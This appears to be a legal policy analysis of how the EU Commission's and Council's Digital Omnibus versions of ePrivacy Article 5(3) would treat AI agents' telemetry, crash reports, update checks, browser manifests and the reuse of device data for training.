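The EU is rewriting Article 5(3) before any court has applied it to an agent. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed new exemptions from the consent requirement as part of the Digital Omnibus. The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, agreed on its own version on 21 October 2026. The European Parliament has not yet adopted a version. Both versions are mainly about cookies, but like the current rule, they apply to any software. They differ on how strict the exemptions should be and whether the rule should stay in the ePrivacy Directive.

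### The Commission's two sets of rules

The Commission would move much of the rule into the GDPR as a new Article 88a. Rijo reports in *EU Council text lists 6 cookie purposes that would need no consent* (2026) that Article 5(3) would no longer apply when the user is a natural person and the information "constitutes or leads to the processing of personal data". Article 88a would require consent unless the storage or access was necessary to transmit a communication, provide a requested service, measure the service's audience, or keep the service or device secure.

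Oddly, an agent's maker would need a better justification for a file that reveals less about the user. A browser manifest that identifies nobody would stay under Article 5(3), which has only two exemptions, while an installation number linked to a user's email address would fall under Article 88a, which has four.

Different authorities could also handle the two files, because the one-stop shop covers the GDPR but not the Directive. A complaint like Hanff's would still be split in two, and there might still be no authority willing to take the part about the manifests.

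The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for a company that can't realistically identify the person. Under the Commission's scheme, the definition would decide which of the two rules applies to a file. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, opposed the change in a joint opinion of 10 February 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* quotes the Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, as warning that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The Council left the definition unchanged.

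### The Council's single list

The Council deleted Article 88a and kept one rule in the Directive, covering any "information". Under that rule, software could store or read information without consent only if this was "solely related to and strictly necessary for" one of six purposes. The Commission's text had required only that it be "necessary".

Two of the six purposes have little to do with most agents: measuring audiences for media services and measuring advertisements matched to the page being viewed. The other four are network transmission, a service the user explicitly requested, the provider's own audience measurement, and technical security. The table gives estimates of whether an agent's functions would be exempt under each version.

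| Agent function | Commission proposal | Council mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Crash report | A report about one machine probably needs consent; a count of crashes may not | Same |
| Usage count | Exempt if aggregated and only for the maker's own use | Exempt if also anonymous and kept apart from other data |
| Update check | Exempt for security fixes | Exempt for security fixes, perhaps only if they change nothing else |
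| Browser manifest | Stays under the current Article 5(3) | Needs consent unless the user requested the browser link |
| Hidden anti-abuse marker | Arguably exempt as security | Probably needs consent |
| Safety log sent to the maker | Exempt if needed to protect the service or device | Same, with a stricter test of necessity |

Cornelißen summarises the exemption for requested services as including the service's functions. The maker of a desktop app might argue that controlling a browser is one of the app's functions, so the manifest needs no consent. But the user must still have explicitly requested the service, and the manifest must be strictly necessary for it. A manifest for a browser that isn't installed would fail the necessity test. The Working Party already examined each function separately in 2012, and the new wording could just confirm that approach.

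The word "solely" would make the CNIL's reasoning in the Bing case part of the law. If a tool uses the same data for two purposes, as Claude Code did with the computer's time zone, each purpose would need its own exemption.

### Usage counts and crash reports

The mandate would let a provider measure its own audience, or hire another company to do it, if the results are anonymous and aggregated. The provider couldn't share the data, combine them with data from elsewhere or use them for anything else. The recitals of a 21 May draft, the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), were stricter. They called for instant anonymisation and ruled out combining the data even with information from the provider's other services.

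A permanent installation number is hard to reconcile with instant anonymisation, because it is meant to recognise the same installation later. A maker could instead have the program store the date of its last report on the device and send one message a month with no identifier. If the maker counted the messages and discarded the IP addresses, it would learn how many installations were active, but not whether they were the same ones as in earlier months.

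It's also unclear whether an installed program is part of the "online service" whose audience the maker may measure. UK law is clearer because it defines the service to include apps and other platforms.

The reform would do less for crash reports. The May recitals described audience measurement as giving insight into a service's "performance and use", so a count of crashes in each version might qualify. But a report that lists the file paths and commands involved in one crash is neither aggregated nor anonymous. Neither text seems to have an equivalent of the UK's reference to technical faults, so makers would probably still have to ask users before sending the reports that help most with repairs.

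Companies whose business is measuring audiences thought the Council's drafts went too far. The Audience Measurement Coalition (2026) complained to the Estonian government about "concerning changes" in a draft from the spring, when Cyprus chaired the negotiations.

### Security fixes

The mandate exempts the technical security of the service or the device, which gives update checks a firmer basis than they have now. The May recitals set conditions for the updates themselves. A security update would have to be strictly necessary, come separately from other changes, and leave the software's functions and the user's settings unchanged. The maker would have to tell the user before each installation and let them turn off automatic updates.

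The Council revised the recitals again in June, so these conditions may have changed. If they remain, many agent updates will fall outside the exemption because agent makers often release fixes and new features together. They would have to release the two separately or get consent to automatic updates.

The condition about functions would be a particular problem for security fixes against prompt injection, because these can work by changing what the agent does. For example, a maker might respond to a new attack by making the agent ask permission before it opens links in emails. A rule that exempts the repair of a memory error but not this change would exclude one of the most useful kinds of protection for agents.

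The conditions would, however, have guarded against what happened when Anthropic added the hidden date marker in an ordinary update whose release notes didn't mention it. A maker that had to package security fixes separately couldn't use them to add unrelated code without consent.

### Resale, distillation and dangerous use

Whether "security of the service" covers checks for resale or distillation depends on the threat. Selling access to a user's stolen login plainly threatens the security of that user's account. Resellers who send so much traffic that the service stops working threaten its availability, which is also a security problem. But a reseller who pays for an account and shares it may only be breaking the maker's terms. Distillation copies the model's abilities through ordinary requests, without disrupting the service for other users.

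The history of the text also suggests a narrow reading. The Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note from the country chairing the negotiations to the other governments, explains that the chair added a separate exemption for preventing fraud in June, with its own safeguards. That draft also had an exemption for security, so the chair evidently didn't think security covered all fraud prevention. The six purposes in the October mandate don't include fraud prevention. The Council may have intended some fraud checks to fit under another heading, but a maker could hardly rely on that.

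Claude Code's date marker would probably fail the Council's test of strict necessity, even on a generous reading of "security", because Anthropic said it already had stronger measures. Anthropic could defend the marker more easily under the Commission's wording, which requires only that it be "necessary".

The mandate's wording doesn't seem to cover safety logs used to find out whether a user is attacking somebody else's network, although preventing such attacks may be the most important reason to monitor agents. A maker that reads extra information from a laptop to detect a hostile email is protecting the user's device. Reading it to detect an attack by the user protects neither the device nor the maker's own service in the ordinary sense.

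The mandate partly answers Craddock's complaint that Article 5(3) does not account for legal duties. According to Rijo, anything outside the list would need either consent or a legal basis in EU or national law. The May recitals limited that legal basis to laws with certain public aims, such as preventing crime. For a high-risk agent, the AI Act's logging duty might qualify, but the Act leaves the ePrivacy Directive unaffected, so a maker would want the final text to settle whether the duty qualifies.

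### Using the data again later

After an agent lawfully reads a file to fix a failing test, its maker may want to train a model on the contents. The mandate permits "subsequent processing of personal data for the same purpose", which Rijo reads as ruling out any other use. The May recitals were more permissive, leaving other uses to the GDPR's ordinary legal bases, including legitimate interests, under which companies should consider people's expectations and the scale of the processing.

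Microsoft made a similar argument before the CNIL in the Bing case and lost. If the final law adopts the May approach, a maker could argue that it may train on files from users' laptops without getting consent under Article 5(3). The Council's mandate also expressly recognises legitimate interests as a possible basis for developing AI, with a right for people to object.

The maker would still have to justify the training. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on legitimate interests, adopted on 10 November, require companies to assess and document such an interest before they start. They can't rely on one if a less intrusive method would reasonably work just as well. A maker with many users who volunteer their sessions might struggle to explain why it also needs everyone else's.

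Health information and other sensitive data would get more protection. The Council would allow such data in a training set only if it remains there incidentally, and a company that found it would normally have to delete it. The May draft did not extend this allowance to sensitive data that people enter in prompts. If an agent reads medical letters, a court would have to decide whether a letter it opened counts as part of a prompt.

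### The abandoned privacy signal

The Commission's Article 88b would have required websites to obey an automatic signal of the user's privacy choices, with an exception for media services. Large browser makers would have had four years to offer the signal. Users could have refused tracking once in their browser settings instead of on every site.

Such a signal could have helped people who use agents to browse. These agents often encounter cookie banners, and if an agent clicks "accept", the click may not count as valid consent. With the signal, the agent could have passed on a choice that the user had made personally. The Commission designed its version for websites, but a similar signal for installed programs could have let people refuse optional telemetry from all their programs at once.

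According to the Council's June note, governments thought they had too little evidence about the signal's effects on the economy and human rights, and also raised technical difficulties. PPC Land attributes the removal to intense industry lobbying in which Google played a central role. *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (Dachwitz, 2026) describes German opposition as well. Nineteen groups have since asked the EU to restore Article 88b, with signals that bind each company for each purpose (Rijo, *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix*, 2026).

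The remaining rule would require companies to let people refuse with one click, and would bar them from asking again for the same purpose for at least four months, rather than the six the Commission had proposed. If a user refused an agent's telemetry, the program would have to store that refusal to avoid asking again too soon.

### Support and opposition

Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Germany wanted an impact assessment first, but it was not asking for stricter privacy rules. It thought three months was long enough for services to wait before asking again after a refusal, and it proposed exceptions that would let them ask sooner. Cornelißen adds that Germany considered the protection of trade secrets too weak.

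Industry had pressed for delay before the vote. In June, FEDMA's joint statement *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026) warned the Council not to sacrifice competitiveness for speed. Germany and seven other countries then asked for more time. The Czech association AAVIT says in *Digital Omnibus* (2026) that it and DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the postponement. Companies that want wide exemptions for security and product improvement have reason to be disappointed with a closed list and a test of strict necessity.

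In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi welcomed the Council's early removal of several changes to the GDPR. But in *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi called the provisions on access to devices "unresolved" and said rejecting the whole package would be safest. Rejection would preserve the current protection but leave courts to decide what "strictly necessary" means for software that hardly existed when legislators chose those words.

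In *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, Berjon takes a position between the two. Berjon finds a few real simplifications in the Commission's proposal but thinks more of its provisions would work against the Commission's own aims. The split between personal and other data on the same laptop looks like a good example of this conflict.

### Enforcement and timetable

Under the Council's mandate, data protection authorities would supervise Article 5(3). This would help in countries where a telecoms regulator now supervises it, because one authority could examine both the reading of a file and the later use of its contents. It would do little for Hanff, since Malta's data protection authority already supervises the rule and still refused his complaint. Because the rule would stay in the Directive, it would also stay outside the one-stop shop, unless the final text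 provides otherwise.

The Commission's version would give Ireland's DPC the lead in most cases about personal data on devices when a maker has its European headquarters in Dublin. France's CNIL, which acted alone against Google and Amazon, could no longer do so in most of these cases. The change might help users in Malta, because at least one authority would clearly be responsible.

Negotiations on the final text can't begin until Parliament has a position. In June, its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report that largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards on people's rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have since tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026).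 The camps in Parliament were still far apart in early October, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026). Rudl reports that Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027.

The Council would give member states 24 months after the law enters into force to change their national rules. If the law entered into force at the end of 2027, some countries might not apply the new exemptions until the end of 2029. The AI Act's logging duties for many high-risk systems are due to start in December 2027, so their makers may have to keep logs for about two years before the new exemptions are available throughout the EU.
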